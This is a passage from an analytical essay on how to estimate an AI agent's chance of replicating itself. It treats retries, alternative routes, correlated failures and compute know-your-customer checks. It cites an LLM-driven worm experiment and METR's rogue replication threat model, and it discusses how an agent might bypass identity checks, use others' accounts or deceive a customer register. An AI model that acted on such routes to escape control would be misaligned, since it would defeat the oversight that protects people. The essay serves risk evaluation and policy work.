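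The reply holds only for retries within the test run. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that includes both kinds of retry. A computer worm is a program that spreads by breaking into machines and copying itself onto them. The researchers released a worm that used a language model to plan its attacks into a closed network of 33 virtual machines. Each machine had at least one planted weakness, and none had active defences. The worm's attempts to gain full control of a machine succeeded 44% of the time. But each attempt was long, and the worm could drop one idea after several failures and try another, so the 44% already includes many smaller retries.

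When a whole attempt failed, another copy of the worm could return to the same machine later. After seven days the worm had gained full control of 23.1 of the 33 machines on average, or 70%. The 44% doesn't include these later visits, but an estimate for the whole week should. The critic's objection therefore holds for retries between attempts, but not for retries within one.

Repeated attempts on the same machine can also make a step's success rate look too low. Suppose the agent takes over an easy machine at the first attempt and then leaves it alone, but fails nine times on a hard one. It has succeeded in one attempt out of ten, although it took over one machine out of two. Guan and colleagues avoided this distortion in part of their analysis by calculating a success rate for each machine and averaging those rates. The worm's average success rate was then 52% on machines with a publicly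 catalogued flaw and 55% on those with a more general weakness, such as a bad configuration, compared with 44% for all attempts together.

### Where one attempt ends

To avoid counting retries twice, an evaluator has to fix where an attempt starts, when it ends and how much the agent may do in between. Everything the agent tries within those limits affects the step success rate p. Only a new attempt, with a new allowance, increases n. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a theoretical paper on human checks in automated work, similarly counts checking, retries and corrections inside each unit of a longer task towards that unit's success. It adds that the test of success must cover any irreversible consequences. In a replication test, an attempt that ends with a working copy but spends all the money shouldn't count as a success if a later step needs that money.

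*VRL-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents learn from repeated attempts at computer tasks, defines an attempt as starting when the evaluator resets the task and ending when the agent succeeds, fails for good or reaches a limit on its interactions with the computer. Individual actions and calls to the model don't count as further attempts. The agent can't return to an intermediate state to try a different action, so each new attempt starts from the beginning. The benchmark reports the share of tasks that the agent solves within a given number of attempts. This measures a campaign under full reset without a formula, although the agent may remember what it learned from earlier failures.

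Some repetitions shouldn't count as new attempts. If a test server crashes, the evaluator has to run the test again, but the agent hasn't used a second chance. *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests agents on writing programs that look for faults in other programs, allows up to two reruns after a technical breakdown. It attaches them to the original run, so they don't enter the estimate as separate results. Errors in the agent's own code count as failures.

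The limits also have to add up. If an agent has a fixed total budget, a longer attempt leaves it with fewer attempts. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), a study of when to restart an agent, handles this by giving each attempt a cap and stopping when the total budget is spent. Let F(c) be the share of attempts that succeed within c calls to the model. For independent attempts with caps c₁ to cₙ, the chance of at least one success is

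1 − (1 − F(c₁))(1 − F(c₂))…(1 − F(cₙ)).

Suppose the agent can make 60 calls in total. It could make two attempts of 30 calls each, or two attempts of 15 followed by one of 30. The second plan has more attempts, but if the task takes at least 20 calls, the two short ones cannot succeed. To judge how much retries help, we therefore need to know the length of each attempt as well as the number of attempts.

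Evaluators need the same care when they multiply across steps. If an agent had 30 calls for the machine step and 30 for the transfer in separate tests, the product of the two rates describes an agent with up to 60 calls for both steps, not 30. Højmark and colleagues avoided this problem by carrying over each run's remaining messages from one milestone to the next.

If a test run were long enough to include all the retries of a real campaign, the objection would not apply, but evaluators seldom run tests nearly that long. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports how success changes with the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Agents solved about 8% of its narrow computer security tasks only with at least 10 million tokens per task, and some took up to 50 million. Raising the limit from one million to ten million tokens improved results on software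 engineering tasks by about 25%. A success rate for a step measured under a low token limit therefore leaves out successes that a longer campaign would produce.

AISI distinguishes two ways to spend a larger budget. The agent can make one long attempt, in which it can explore and recover from mistakes, or several shorter attempts that each start afresh. The long attempt resembles full retention because the agent keeps its work after a mistake, while the shorter ones resemble full reset. The retry formula for whole runs covers only the shorter attempts, so its estimate can be misleadingly low for hard tasks. For example, no model that AISI tested could complete a simulated network attack called "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped each run at 10 million tokens would have measured a success rate of zero, and 1 − (1 − 0)ⁿ is zero for any number of retries,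 even though a single run with a larger budget could succeed.

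## The objection from alternative routes and substitute providers

An agent that keeps failing at a step can also look for another way to get what the step was meant to provide. For example, an evaluator may list "rent a machine" as a step, but the agent only needs a machine and may be able to get one another way. Critics of multiplying step probabilities therefore argue that even accurate success rates can mislead, because they describe the evaluator's plan, which the agent may not follow.

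An agent can depart from the plan by substitution or bypass. In a substitution, it performs a listed step by other means, such as applying to a second provider after the first refuses, and this changes the probability of that step. In a bypass, it takes a route that skips one or more steps, such as gaining control of a machine without ever having money, and this changes which probabilities should be multiplied.

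### Three providers, or a way round two steps

In the five-step example, having three independent providers to try raises the agent's chance of getting a machine from 30% to 66%, and its chance of completing all five steps from 6.5% to 14%. If the providers share an obstacle, such as the same identity check, the gain is smaller.

Even with unlimited providers, the total would rise only to 21.6%, because the agent still needs money at the start and has three steps left after it gets the machine. Substitutes at a step with success rate p can multiply the total by at most 1/p, which is 3.3 for the machine but only 1.1 for the money. They can therefore raise the total most at the hardest step.

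Now add a second route that reaches a machine with a chance of 0.1 and skips the first two steps. The listed route reaches a machine with a chance of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. If the two routes are independent, both fail with a chance of 0.73 × 0.9, and the last three steps multiply to 0.24. The total is

0.24 × (1 − 0.73 × 0.9) = 8.2%.

Ten such routes would give a total of 18%. Adding more can't raise it above 24%, because whichever route the AI takes, it still has to transfer the files, start a working copy and keep it running.

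Even the small gain from 6.5% to 8.2% assumes that the agent always tries the second route when the first fails. If it does so only half the time, the total is 7.4%. It also assumes that machines from both routes are equally useful. If copies on machines from the second route stay up 20% of the time instead of 50%, the total is 7.2%.

An evaluator can repair the product by defining the step by its result, as "the agent controls a suitable machine, by whatever means". The first two steps then become one, with a success rate of 34.3%, and the product is correct again. But a test with one simulated provider can't measure that rate. The evaluator would have to let the agent try every means it might use in reality, which would make testing this one step nearly as demanding as an end-to-end test.

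### From the weakest link to blocking sets

The weakest-link argument limited the chance of replication to 30% in the five-step example. That limit no longer holds once a second route exists, because the agent doesn't have to rent a machine. An agent that never failed at the last three steps would then replicate in 34.3% of runs.

The argument still works if a set of steps takes the place of the single step. A blocking set is a set of steps such that every route needs at least one of them. If the agent replicates, it must have completed at least one step in the set. Adding up the chances gives an upper limit, as it did for retries:

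P(replication) ≤ the sum of the success rates in the blocking set.

Renting a machine and taking the second route form a blocking set, with a limit of 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, or 40%. Staying up is a blocking set by itself, with a limit of 50%. If ten routes besides renting lead to a machine, each with a rate of 0.1, the first sum rises to 1.3, and the limit is useless because it exceeds 100%. The 50% limit from staying up doesn't change, because every route still includes that step. An agent that can do none of the steps in a blocking set can't replicate, however many times it tries.

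To show that an agent cannot replicate, evaluators therefore need to show that it fails at a step every route requires. Replication by definition has two such steps: the agent must gain control of a machine that can run the model, and a copy of the model must respond from that machine. But an agent may be able to complete each step in many ways. Evaluators can most easily test one way, such as passing an identity check, and failing that test is little evidence that the agent cannot complete the step if other ways exist.

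Which routes count also depends on the definition of replication. An agent could copy only its instructions and harness, and have the copy use a model that someone else hosts, without transferring any weights. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* would not count this as replication, because it requires the weights to be on the new machine. Under a looser definition, the agent doesn't need to transfer the weights, so the 24% ceiling no longer holds.

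### What an untested route does to a record of failures

Additional routes also weaken the evidence from failed tests. The rule that Bishop and Povyakalo derived for safety systems covers this case. As Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues restate it, the rule counts tests over each "minimal cut set", a set of components whose joint failure makes the system fail, with no unnecessary components. If we treat replication as the system's failure and completing a step as a component's failure, each minimal cut set is a route.

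Suppose that every test at every step has failed. For each route, add up the tests of its steps, and let N be the smallest total. With a confidence of 1 − α, the chance of replicating in one run is at most

ln(1/α) / N.

To see why, let q be the chance of replicating, let nᵢ be the number of tests at step i, and let pᵢ be the success rate at that step. Suppose each step is worth nᵢ points, and a run's score is the total for the steps the agent completes. A run in which the agent replicates includes a whole route, so its score is at least N, and the average score over all runs is at least qN. If the prepared states are no harder than the real ones, the average is also at most n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + …. The chance that all the tests fail is (1 − p₁)^n₁ × (1 − p₂)^n₂ × …, which is at most e^(−(n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + …)). This is at most e^(−qN), so if q were greater than ln(1/α)/N, the chance of all the tests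 failing would be below α.

For the forty failures on "Implement paper", the rule gives the same 9% limit as before if the four milestones form the only route. If an untested shortcut replaced the first two milestones, the least-tested route would include only twenty of those failures, and the limit would double to 18%. If an untested shortcut replaced all four, the failures would set no limit. Running more tests on the known routes can't correct for an overlooked one.

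### The same runs, graded twice

In September 2024, Højmark and colleagues tested how far alternative routes distort a multiplied estimate. They gave agents ten tasks with two to eight milestones each. GPT-4o attempted six of the tasks and the older GPT-3.5-turbo four. One task was to work out how long the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to cover the distance to the Moon, and another was to follow a trail of puzzles through a series of folders. The researchers chose tasks in which each part depended on the one before, which favours the milestone method.

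For each task, they ran the agent 100 times from start to finish, with at most 30 messages per run, and took 100 samples at each milestone. They instructed the agent to submit an answer at every milestone, then graded the full runs in two ways. Under strict grading, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted every intermediate answer and the final answer correctly and in order. Under outcome grading, only the final answer counted. The table gives the results as percentages.

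| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper end of its 97.5% interval | Whole runs, strict grading | Whole runs, outcome grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 |
| Marathon pace | 17.6 | 23.2 | 20 | 25 |
| Fibonacci square | 24.8 | 32.8 | 27 | 29 |
| Secret Santa | 31.7 | 39.8 | 38 | 48 |
| Debugging program | 36.4 | 45.2 | 30 | 40 |
| Scavenger hunt | 39.2 | 47.7 | 46 | 79 |
| Freon volume | 55.6 | 64.9 | 58 | 91 |
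| Collatz sequence | 66.6 | 75.3 | 72 | 76 |
| Food sales | 76.9 | 84.4 | 73 | 95 |
| Double then double | 95.2 | 96.6 | 96 | 96 |

The milestone estimates were good under strict grading, where only one task, "agent script", had a success rate outside the interval. Under outcome grading, seven tasks had success rates outside the interval. The outcome rate was above the milestone estimate in all ten tasks, by 14 percentage points on average.

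The researchers graded the same runs twice, so the difference between the last two columns is the number of runs that reached the right answer without meeting all the milestones. These made up 121 of the 582 successes, or about a fifth. The scavenger hunt, freon volume and food sales tasks account for 88 of them. The doubling task, in which the agent repeatedly doubles a number and submits the result, had none.

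Agents missed the milestones for several reasons. In one task, one part had only twelve possible answers, so an agent could guess correctly after failing the earlier parts. In another, the model calculated in marathons per hour instead of the kilometres per hour the researchers expected. But sometimes a model did the expected work and forgot to submit an intermediate answer, or submitted it in the wrong form. These cases also make the milestone estimate too low, even though the agent took no alternative route, so the share of successes that came from other routes is probably less than a fifth.

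Some of the seven misses are weak evidence. A success rate from 100 runs has a typical error of about four percentage points when the true rate is near 25% or 75%. The rates for marathon pace and the Collatz sequence were less than two points above their intervals, so chance could explain both.

The error under strict grading came from the solutions that attempts at the second milestone started from, and had nothing to do with alternative routes. Only seven of the first hundred attempts at "agent script" passed the first milestone, all with poor solutions, and every attempt at the second milestone had to start from one of these. When the researchers used a human-written solution as the starting point instead, the estimate rose from 0.1% to 4.3%, well above the 1% from whole runs.

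The experiment supports the critics on the direction of the error more than on its size. Apart from "agent script", where the rates rest on a handful of successes, no estimate was too low by more than about a factor of two. The experiment also tested models that are now old on general tasks. None of the tasks involved replication, so the agent never faced a provider that refused it or a machine that disappeared. Alternative routes could matter more for getting a machine, which is a much more open-ended problem than doubling a number.

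### When another route helps the agent

An alternative route helps only if the agent recognises that its first approach has failed, switches to another, and can carry out the new one. Departing from the usual approach can also make an agent less likely to succeed. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compares repeated runs of the same model on the same task and finds that runs that stayed closer to the usual set of tools succeeded more often.

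That comparison can't show that leaving the path caused the failures, because something else in a run, such as an early misunderstanding, might have caused both. The method also works less well when a task has several equally good solutions, because the usual set then contains only the tools those solutions share. Still, the comparison is a reason not to give an unfamiliar route the same success rate as a familiar one.

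A less reliable route can still save the agent a lot of effort. The theoretical paper *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) adds up the chances of all the paths that end in success. Let F(t) be the chance that the agent has reached an acceptable result, by any path, within t actions. If it starts afresh after every t actions, it needs 1/F(t) trials on average, or t/F(t) actions in total. The best t is the one that minimizes this total.

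Suppose a listed route takes 50 actions and succeeds 30% of the time. An agent that knows only this route needs about 167 actions per success on average. If a shortcut takes ten actions and succeeds 10% of the time, an agent that repeats only the shortcut until it works needs 100. The shortcut succeeds a third as often, but each attempt takes a fifth as many actions. An evaluator who tested only the listed route would therefore overestimate the effort the agent needs. This advantage assumes that the agent loses only time when it fails. If a failed shortcut also loses the agent its account, the agent might do better on the slower route.

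### METR's argument that no single barrier is decisive

In November 2024, METR applied similar reasoning to the real world in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, arguing that no single barrier to replication is decisive (in the terms used above, none is a blocking set). To replicate outside a laboratory, an agent has to get computing power, set it up, and avoid being shut down, and it may find a way around the obstacles to each. If one provider checks identities and refuses the agent, the agent may find a less strict provider, buy machines, or use other people's. Authorities can close one site but may not be able to close all the others.

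If this is right, it defeats any argument that one obstacle makes replication impossible, but it doesn't show that replication is likely. If there were five obstacles and each stopped half of the attempts that reached it, about 97% of attempts made without retries would fail, even though no single obstacle was decisive. A defender of the multiplied estimate can therefore accept METR's claim and still expect a low chance of success in one run. To show that replication is likely, the critic must also show that retries are easy or that there are enough routes around the harder obstacles.

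The obstacles also depend on who starts the process. Air and colleagues distinguish an agent that humans deliberately release from one that acts on its own initiative, and note that the second faces additional barriers. People who release an agent can supply the first machine and a copy of the weights, but an agent trying to leave its developer's computers may have to obtain both itself.

### Whether governments can restrict access to computing

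The strongest reply to METR is that most routes to a machine draw on a supply that governments could control. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, reports that a handful of factories make nearly all high-end AI chips. Relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI chips by performance. If all the owners of these data centres checked their customers, an agent that one owner refused would have few equally good substitutes.

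*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that the US government require computing providers to identify their clients, as banks do. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* similarly proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to make their foreign resellers do the same.

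Both proposals address problems other than AI self-replication. The first is meant mainly to improve oversight of AI developers and close gaps in export controls. The second is meant to address foreign customers' misuse of American cloud services, and its reporting duties for AI concern the training of large models. An agent that rents two processors to run a copy of itself would be a small customer, and it might use the account of someone who has already passed the check.

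*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that agents themselves be required to show a credential proving who authorised them whenever they deal with a participating organisation. This would affect several steps, because an agent without a credential couldn't easily sell its work, make payments or rent a machine. But the proposal explicitly leaves break-ins to network security, and its effect would depend on how many organisations refuse agents without a credential.

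A version of the five-step example, again with made-up figures, shows what such checks can achieve. The agent can apply to three independent providers, each with a success rate of 0.3, and also has the second route, with its chance of 0.1. A strict check lowers a provider's rate to 0.03.

| Providers' policy | Chance of completing all the steps |
|---|---|
| No strict checks | 15.2% |
| Two of three check strictly | 9.0% |
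| All three check strictly | 4.1% |
| All three refuse every agent | 2.4% |

Strict checks at all three providers remove almost three quarters of the risk, so a barrier can be well worth having even if it doesn't remove all of it. But if one provider doesn't take part, well over half of the original risk remains. Even a perfect barrier to renting leaves 2.4%, because the agent can still use the second route. To reduce the risk further, a government would have to make that route harder or act on the three steps both routes share.

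Barnett also argues that concentration may protect less well against replication than against the training of dangerous models. A leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train but only a few, in a single cluster, to run. Checks on large data centres could therefore stop most large training runs and still miss a copy on a small cluster. To control copies, governments would have to monitor small clusters too, which Barnett considers much harder and perhaps prohibitively so. Chips are also spreading, partly through smuggling, and smuggled chips may leave no records to trace them by.

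Governments could respond by closing the routes that avoid large providers. Barnett recommends that they limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage these buyers to rent computing power remotely. Governments could also require that new chips work only once their location is verified. If such measures succeeded, nearly every machine that can run a large model would be in a data centre whose owner is known. Those owners' checks, together with protection against break-ins, would then come close to a blocking set. Whether METR's claim holds therefore depends partly on policy.

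Restrictions could also limit the number of copies without preventing every one. A large operation is easier to detect than a few copies on scattered machines because it needs many machines and a lot of money. It's therefore consistent to believe both that no barrier would stop every copy and that governments could keep agents away from most of the world's computing power.

The timing of the restrictions also matters. Barnett considers the release of autonomous models almost impossible to reverse. Even extreme measures, such as disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses or shutting down global internet infrastructure, might not remove a dangerous model that can replicate. *Law at the Speed of AI* predicts that registration will cover more agents if it is a condition of deployment from the start than if governments introduce it after agents are widely used.

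## Whether repeated attempts and substitute routes fail together

Three independent providers raised the agent's chance of getting a machine from 30% to 66%. Suppose instead that half the time one obstacle, such as an identity check that the agent can't pass, blocks every provider, and that otherwise each provider accepts the agent with a chance of 0.6. An evaluator who tests a single provider still measures 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. But three providers now give the agent a chance of only

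0.5 × (1 − 0.4³) = 47%,

and no number of providers gives more than 50%. In the five-step example, the agent's chance of completing everything is then 10% with three providers, compared with 14% if they decide independently.

In the extreme case, every provider accepts the agent in 30% of campaigns and none does in the other 70%, so trying a second provider never helps. The step success rate is 30% in all these cases. To add retries to the multiplied estimate, a critic therefore needs to know how often a second attempt succeeds after the first has failed, which can't be calculated from the step rate alone.

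### Common causes in reliability engineering

Engineers have the same problem with backup equipment. If a safety pump fails on one demand in 100, two independent pumps both fail on one demand in 10,000. But two pumps that share a power supply can fail together. Rausand and Lundteigen explain in their teaching material, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, that such common-cause failures undo the effect of redundancy. They date the first guideline on modelling these failures to a 1975 American study of reactor safety.

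The most widely used model has one extra parameter, β, the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page in a software manual, states the main assumption that every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs. If β is 10% for the pumps, a common cause stops both on one demand in 1,000, ten times as often as independence predicts. A third pump barely helps, because the common cause stops it too.

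This version of the model ignores the chance that several components fail separately at the same time. That is reasonable for pumps, which rarely fail, but not for providers that refuse the agent 70% of the time. Including separate failures, the chance that all three providers refuse is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4³ = 53%. The common obstacle accounts for 0.5 of each provider's 0.7 chance of refusing, so β is 71%. If an obstacle might block two providers but not the third, engineers would use a more detailed model, with separate shares for failures that affect one, two and three components.

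Common causes also affect how much evidence a series of failures provides. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, lets analysts count a component's successive failures within a short time as one failure if a bad repair of the first problem caused the later ones. By the same reasoning, if a provider rejects the same document ten times, the ten refusals are little more evidence than one.

Governments can create a common cause deliberately. In the previous section's example of strict checks, an agent had a 3% chance of passing each of three independent checks, and so an 8.7% chance of passing at least one. If all three providers relied on the same register of verified customers, the agent would pass all three checks or none, and its chance of passing any would stay at 3%. Its overall chance of replicating would fall from 4.1% to 3.0%, not far above the 2.4% that remains when every provider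 refuses all agents. But an agent that deceived the register once could rent machines from every provider.

### One hidden fact behind several steps

Dependence can also raise the agent's chance if it links different steps, not just different attempts at one step. In the earlier example of flawed targets, the agent passed both steps 10% of the time, not 1%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give the general form, in which a hidden fact that is true with probability r decides every attempt in a campaign. The chance of passing two steps is then r, not r². For an AI agent, such a fact might be whether its computer has an internet connection, which it needs both to rent another machine and to send files there.

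The same fact makes retries useless. The table compares an agent whose success depends on one hidden fact with an agent whose attempts are independent. Both must pass four steps, with a success rate of one in ten at each. Both also have full retention, so they lose only the attempt when they fail.

| Attempts allowed | Independent attempts | One hidden fact |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 20 | 13% | 10% |
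| 100 | 99% | 10% |

If a common cause affects the whole task, the multiplied estimate is a thousand times too low for four attempts, and the retry formula is ten times too high for a hundred. The common cause therefore weakens the defender's case for the multiplied estimate in a short campaign and the critic's case against it in a long one.

### Three runs of the same task

Evaluators have to repeat the same task to find out how strongly failures cluster. *Capable but Unreliable* uses records from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks involving software such as calendars, spreadsheets and online shops, which 22 models each attempted three times. Three complete runs exist for 2,286 model-task pairs. The last column of the table gives the shares that would result if every run had the same 23.6% chance of success, which is the overall average.

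| Successful runs out of three | Pairs | Share of pairs | Share at one average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,485 | 65.0% | 44.5% |
| One | 267 | 11.7% | 41.4% |
| Two | 248 | 10.8% | 12.8% |
| Three | 286 | 12.5% | 1.3% |

If every run had the same average chance of success, all three runs would fail in about 45% of pairs and give mixed results in 54%. The actual shares were 65% and 22.5%. The success rate was 24% on the first run, 10% after one failure, and 6% after two. At least one of the three runs succeeded in 35% of pairs, compared with the 55% given by the retry formula.

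No run affected the others, so the clustering comes from differences between the pairs. Some tasks were nearly hopeless for some models and others were easy, and a pair that has just failed is more likely to be one of the hopeless ones. Cui, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RetryRoute*, prove a general rule for this. Let each case have its own success rate q, and let p be the average of these rates and v their variance. If attempts at the same case are independent, the chance of success after one failure is

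p − v / (1 − p).

The chance of a failure followed by a success is the average of (1 − q)q, which equals p − p² − v. Dividing this by the chance of a failure, 1 − p, gives the formula. So unless the agent learns from its failures, a retry is never more likely to succeed than the first attempt, and it is less likely to succeed if the cases differ at all. In the provider example, q is either 0 or 0.6, so v is 0.09. The chance of acceptance falls from 30% at the first provider to 17% at the second and 8% at the third.

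Toolathlon probably overstates the clustering that a developer would see with one model, since part of the variance comes from differences in skill between 22 models. The models are also old, and the best succeeded in only 38.6% of runs. But *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) found strong clustering in ten recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each model was given 280 chains of twenty programming requests, each request building on the code left by the one before. On average, a single attempt completed 51% of the chains, and at least one of eight attempts completed 71%. If the eight attempts had been independent, each with a 51% chance of success, at least one would have completed more than 99% of the chains.

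*Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) reports a similar gap for an older programming agent that started each attempt from scratch. The agent solved 33% of its tasks in one attempt and 50% within five. If the attempts had been independent, it would have been expected to solve 87% within five.

An evaluator who makes only one attempt per case can't detect whether attempts tend to fail together. A single application in each of a hundred campaigns yields about thirty acceptances whether the providers decide independently or share an obstacle. To estimate v, the evaluator has to make at least two attempts in the same campaign.

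### Switching to another model or method

An agent can avoid the difficulty that stopped it by switching to another route, unless that route has the same difficulty. Cui and colleagues' rule also applies here. After a failure on one route, the chance of success on another falls by the covariance of their success rates divided by 1 − p, where p is the success rate of the route that failed. The covariance measures how much the two routes tend to be hard in the same cases. If it is zero, failure on the first route doesn't change the chance of success on the second.

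Cui and colleagues measured whether retries and substitutes fail together, using models that edit images on request. On one benchmark, after a fast model failed, retrying it succeeded 14% of the time, while switching to a slower model of a different kind succeeded 44% of the time. But the slower model succeeded on 73% of all requests, so many of the requests the fast model failed were also hard for the slower one. Across all six models tested, a retry succeeded only 17% to 53% as often as a first attempt.

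The overlap can be much larger. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, all ten models failed on 16% of the 280 chains at the first attempt, and all ten succeeded on another 16%. If the models had failed independently, fewer than one chain would have fallen into either group. The stronger models completed the requests the weaker ones could, plus some harder ones, so replacing one model with another of similar strength would have helped little.

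An agent that tries to replicate usually keeps the same model when it changes route, so the model's weaknesses can cause failures on every route. If it loses track of long tasks, it will do so whether it rents a machine or breaks into one. Failures from these weaknesses may therefore overlap more between routes than failures did between image-editing models. Failures from outside obstacles may overlap less, because the two routes face different defences. None of these experiments measured the overlap for replication.

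Repeated attempts don't always fail together. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a small model solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which involves moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, with a separate call to the model for each move. In two test runs over the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times. At an error rate of roughly one in 1,000, each run would contain about ten errors, so a strong common cause would probably have produced some overlap. The researchers then asked for several answers to every move and accepted one only when it was three votes ahead of any other. With this method, the system completed more than a million moves without an error.

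Even there, some moves were unusually hard. The first two answers were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers reduced these shared errors by discarding answers that were very long or in the wrong format, which were often signs of faulty reasoning. Their method works well because the moves are so alike. For each move, the model is given the strategy and the current position, and has to apply one simple rule. The steps of replication differ much more, both from one another and between providers or machines.

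### Noticing that an attempt has failed

The retry formula also assumes that the agent knows when it has failed. An agent that mistakes a failure for a success won't try again. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, add this to the formula for robots. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the agent judges the result correctly with probability a. It stops when it believes it has succeeded, and otherwise discards the result and tries again. On any attempt, it stops at a real success with probability pa and at an unnoticed failure with probability (1 − p)(1 − a). With endless retries, its chance of stopping at a real success is therefore

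pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)).

For a step with a 30% success rate, the results are as follows.

| Accuracy of the agent's judgement | Up to three tries | Endless tries |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66% | 100% |
| 90% | 57% | 79% |
| 70% | 40% | 50% |
| 50% | 26% | 30% |

An agent that judges its results by tossing a coin gains nothing from retries. With three tries, it succeeds less often than with one unchecked attempt, because it sometimes rejects a real success and then runs out of tries.

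The formula slightly understates the chance of replication, since a working copy keeps running even if the agent wrongly concludes that it has failed and starts another. If real successes persist in this way, only failures that the agent mistakes for successes lower the chance, and the limit becomes p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − a)). This limit is 81% for an accuracy of 90% and 59% for an accuracy of 70%.

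Common causes of failure make an agent's poor judgement of its own success more harmful. Each failure makes it more likely that the case is hard, so a larger share of later apparent successes are false. If the chance of success has dropped to 8%, as at the third provider above, an agent that judges its results with 90% accuracy is wrong more often than right when it believes it has succeeded. Cui and colleagues found this pattern in their image experiments, where a second automatic judge confirmed 84% to 93% of the successes that the first judge had accepted at the first attempt, but only 51% to 75% of those accepted after a failure.

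How well agents judge their own work depends on the kind of work. Wang and colleagues treat this accuracy as close to 100% for software, because a program reports an error when it fails. But a program can run without errors and still do the wrong thing. When Cuadron and Gupta had their ten models review finished code, half of it wrong, the models judged it correctly only 53% of the time. At that accuracy, endless retries would raise a 30% success rate to just 33%.

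Many replication failures are easy for the agent to notice, such as a provider refusing its request or a copy not responding to a message. The agent is more likely to miss a failure when faulty work looks finished, for example if a copy answers a short test question but runs out of memory on a longer task. Retries will help less in these cases if the agent has to judge for itself whether an attempt failed.

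### Repeating a failed action and recovering from it

An agent that notices a failure still has to do something different. In the Toolathlon records, models called the same tool again after about 47% of errors, in successful and failed runs alike. Some of these repeat calls may be reasonable, since the second call may correct the first.

Departures from the usual path also tended to continue. *Capable but Unreliable* defines the usual path as the set of tools used in most successful runs of a task. After a call to a tool outside this set, the next call was about 23 percentage points more likely to be outside it too than after a call within it. This tendency was somewhat stronger in failed runs. Successful and failed runs were hard to tell apart until the second half, so the trouble seems to have built up gradually.

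If failures build up within a run, a fresh start may help. The study estimates that restarting the one-third of runs that had strayed furthest by the three-quarter mark would raise their success rate from 45% to 54%. Nobody has tested this, and the estimate covers only pairs with mixed results. For the 65% of pairs in which every run failed, a new run would usually fail too.

Yang also recommends starting each retry afresh, arguing that the record of a failed attempt misleads the model. One programming agent solved 76.1% of its tasks at the first attempt and 81.2% within three attempts, but the expected figure for three independent attempts is 98.6%. Yang attributes the gap to the failed attempts left in the model's input, and calculates that later attempts succeeded only 11% of the time. But this calculation estimates one unknown from one observed number, so it can't separate the effect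 of the record from the effect of hard tasks. Agents that did start afresh fell even further short of the success rate expected if attempts were independent.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six very small models and found that they became more likely to repeat a failed call when the input included that call and its error message. When the models chose among four possible actions, the average probability of the failed one rose from 6% to 54%. The models tended to copy the call's exact text, and replacing that text with a short description of the failure removed about three quarters of the effect.

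Deleting the failed attempt made repetition worse, because a model that always picks its most likely action will pick the same one again from the same input. A fresh start helps only if something differs the second time, such as a random choice or new information. The largest model tested had 1.7 billion parameters, and the tendency to copy weakened with size, so the result may not apply to models that could plausibly replicate themselves.

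Tests of recovery give very different results depending on how the failures arise. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *AEROS*, simulated a robot arm whose program made one operation fail at random half the time. The robot completed its task in 49% of trials without a retry, in 79% with one retry, and in all 100 trials when it could also reset the faulty part and plan again. The researchers made the failures independent, so the 79% was, as expected, close to the 75% the retry formula gives for two tries.

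Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, instead started from twelve situations in which an agent had actually failed. Three GPT-5.6 models tried to recover by retrying, checking the current result or handing over to a new agent. The actions that had done best in earlier trials worked only about 1% to 8% of the time in the tests set aside to measure success. Situations chosen because an agent failed in them will tend to be hard, as Cui and colleagues' rule predicts. The test's format also contributed to the low figures, because the model didn't follow the required protocol in 487 of the 864 trials, and most trials never reached the final check.

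Outside information can help an agent recover. When Cuadron and Gupta told their models only that verification had failed, the models repaired 28% to 60% of the newly broken tests, compared with 8% to 30% without the message. When the models got one such message and one repair attempt after each failed request, the share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. Starting over without the message didn't help.

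Repeating the message had less and less effect. Two of the models repaired about 30% of their mistakes after one message and 54% to 59% after eight, while eight independent tries at 30% would have repaired 94%. Telling a model once which tests had failed achieved about as much as sending the bare message three times. An agent that tries to replicate would get both specific and uninformative feedback. An installation error often names the missing part, so retries may work well there. A provider that refuses an application without giving a reason leaves the agent to guess what to change.

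## What failed attempts cost and when copies multiply

A provider that refuses an application may also close the agent's account or warn other providers, and then guessing what to change no longer helps the agent. The retry formulas assumed that the agent could keep trying after every failure until its budget ran out. Retries raise the agent's chance as much as critics of the multiplied estimate expect only if that assumption is roughly true.

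### How often a failure is final

Suppose each failure ends the campaign with probability h and otherwise costs only the attempt. Let s be the chance that the agent eventually passes a step with success rate p. It passes at the first attempt with a chance of p. With a chance of (1 − p)(1 − h), it fails but survives the failure, and then it faces the same step with the same chance s as before. So

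s = p + (1 − p)(1 − h)s,

and solving for s gives

s = p / (p + h − ph).

For the machine step, with p = 0.3 and h = 0.2, this is 0.3/0.44, or 68%. The middle column of the table shows the product of the s values for all five steps in the example. The last column is for an agent that must return to the first step after each failure it survives. A whole run then behaves like one step with a success rate of 6.5%, so the same formula applies.

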